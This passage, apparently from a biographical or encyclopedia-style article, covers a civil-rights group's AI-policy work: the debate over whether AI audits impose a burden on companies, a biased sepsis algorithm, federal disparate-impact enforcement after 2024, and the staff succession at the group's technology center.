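Another objection, which the White House has supported, is that testing and paperwork slow down useful products. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a tracker from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, quotes a December 2025 executive order that calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order includes a plan to sue states with stricter AI laws or revoke their grants. According to the tracker, the order has exceptions for child safety, government procurement and data-centre infrastructure, but not for discrimination.

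Bagchi answered, in several versions, that something isn't innovation if it leaves people out. This redefines "innovation" but doesn't address the burden on companies. A company could accept his definition and still find that an audit delayed its product by six months.

Claudia Ruiz of UnidosUS, a Latino civil-rights group, gave a better answer on the same podcast. She said researchers at Duke University Hospital built an algorithm to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in children. By her account, it made Latino children look healthier than they were because they tended to reach a doctor later. Here the unfairness was also a medical error, so checking the results by group would have made the algorithm more accurate. But a fairer system will sometimes be less accurate or more expensive.

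The costs also depend on how Congress writes the rules. The version of the privacy bill that advocates discussed in May 2024 required companies with the most data to do thorough impact assessments. Other companies had to evaluate an algorithm's design only if they knowingly developed it for important decisions. They could hire an independent auditor or share the evaluation with a federal agency. Bagchi could have used this to answer the objection directly.

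### Federal policy after 2024

While Bagchi was at the Center, in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Congress had written that standard into employment law in 1991, so the order could not repeal it, and rejected applicants could still sue. But they lost much of the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records, which matters a great deal when applicants can't see a pattern in the employer's hiring themselves.

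In a July 2026 letter, the Leadership Conference (2026) and its allies asked a House Democratic commission on AI to support writing disparate-impact liability and mandatory bias testing into law. They also opposed any language overriding state laws. They evidently did not want to rely on existing statutes and on agencies whose priorities change with the president. It is unclear whether the agencies had resumed any of this enforcement by late 2026.

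### Succession

The Leadership Conference's May 2025 white paper *Civil Rights Design Labs* credits Bagchi among the staff who helped draft it. It is the latest dated Center publication known to name him, though he could have done the work earlier.

Alejandra Montoya-Boyer had been the Center's senior director since at least April 2024 and still held that title on 23 July 2025, when the Leadership Conference published her criticism of the administration's AI Action Plan. By 18 September she was vice president, the title she used to sign a letter to a House subcommittee defending state AI laws (The Leadership Conference, 2025). On 2 October the Leadership Conference advertised her old job, which involves leading a team of five and reporting to the vice president (*Sr. Director, Center*, 2025).

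Bagchi had therefore given up the title by mid-September 2025, probably not long before. No public notice of his departure or next job has turned up. His Leadership Conference staff page was still stored in August 2026 with his old title, but the page is undated, and Montoya-Boyer had been vice president for eleven months by then.

Under her, the Center has continued to demand civil-rights protections in any federal AI law and has taken on newer subjects. In May 2026 she told Hendrix (2026), in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*, that she wanted prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Center was still "a little bit new" to the fights over data centres. The programme for the Center's convening that month listed a Google policy executive for a session on how companies could use the Innovation Framework, according to The Leadership Conference's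 *All Eyes on Tech* (2026).
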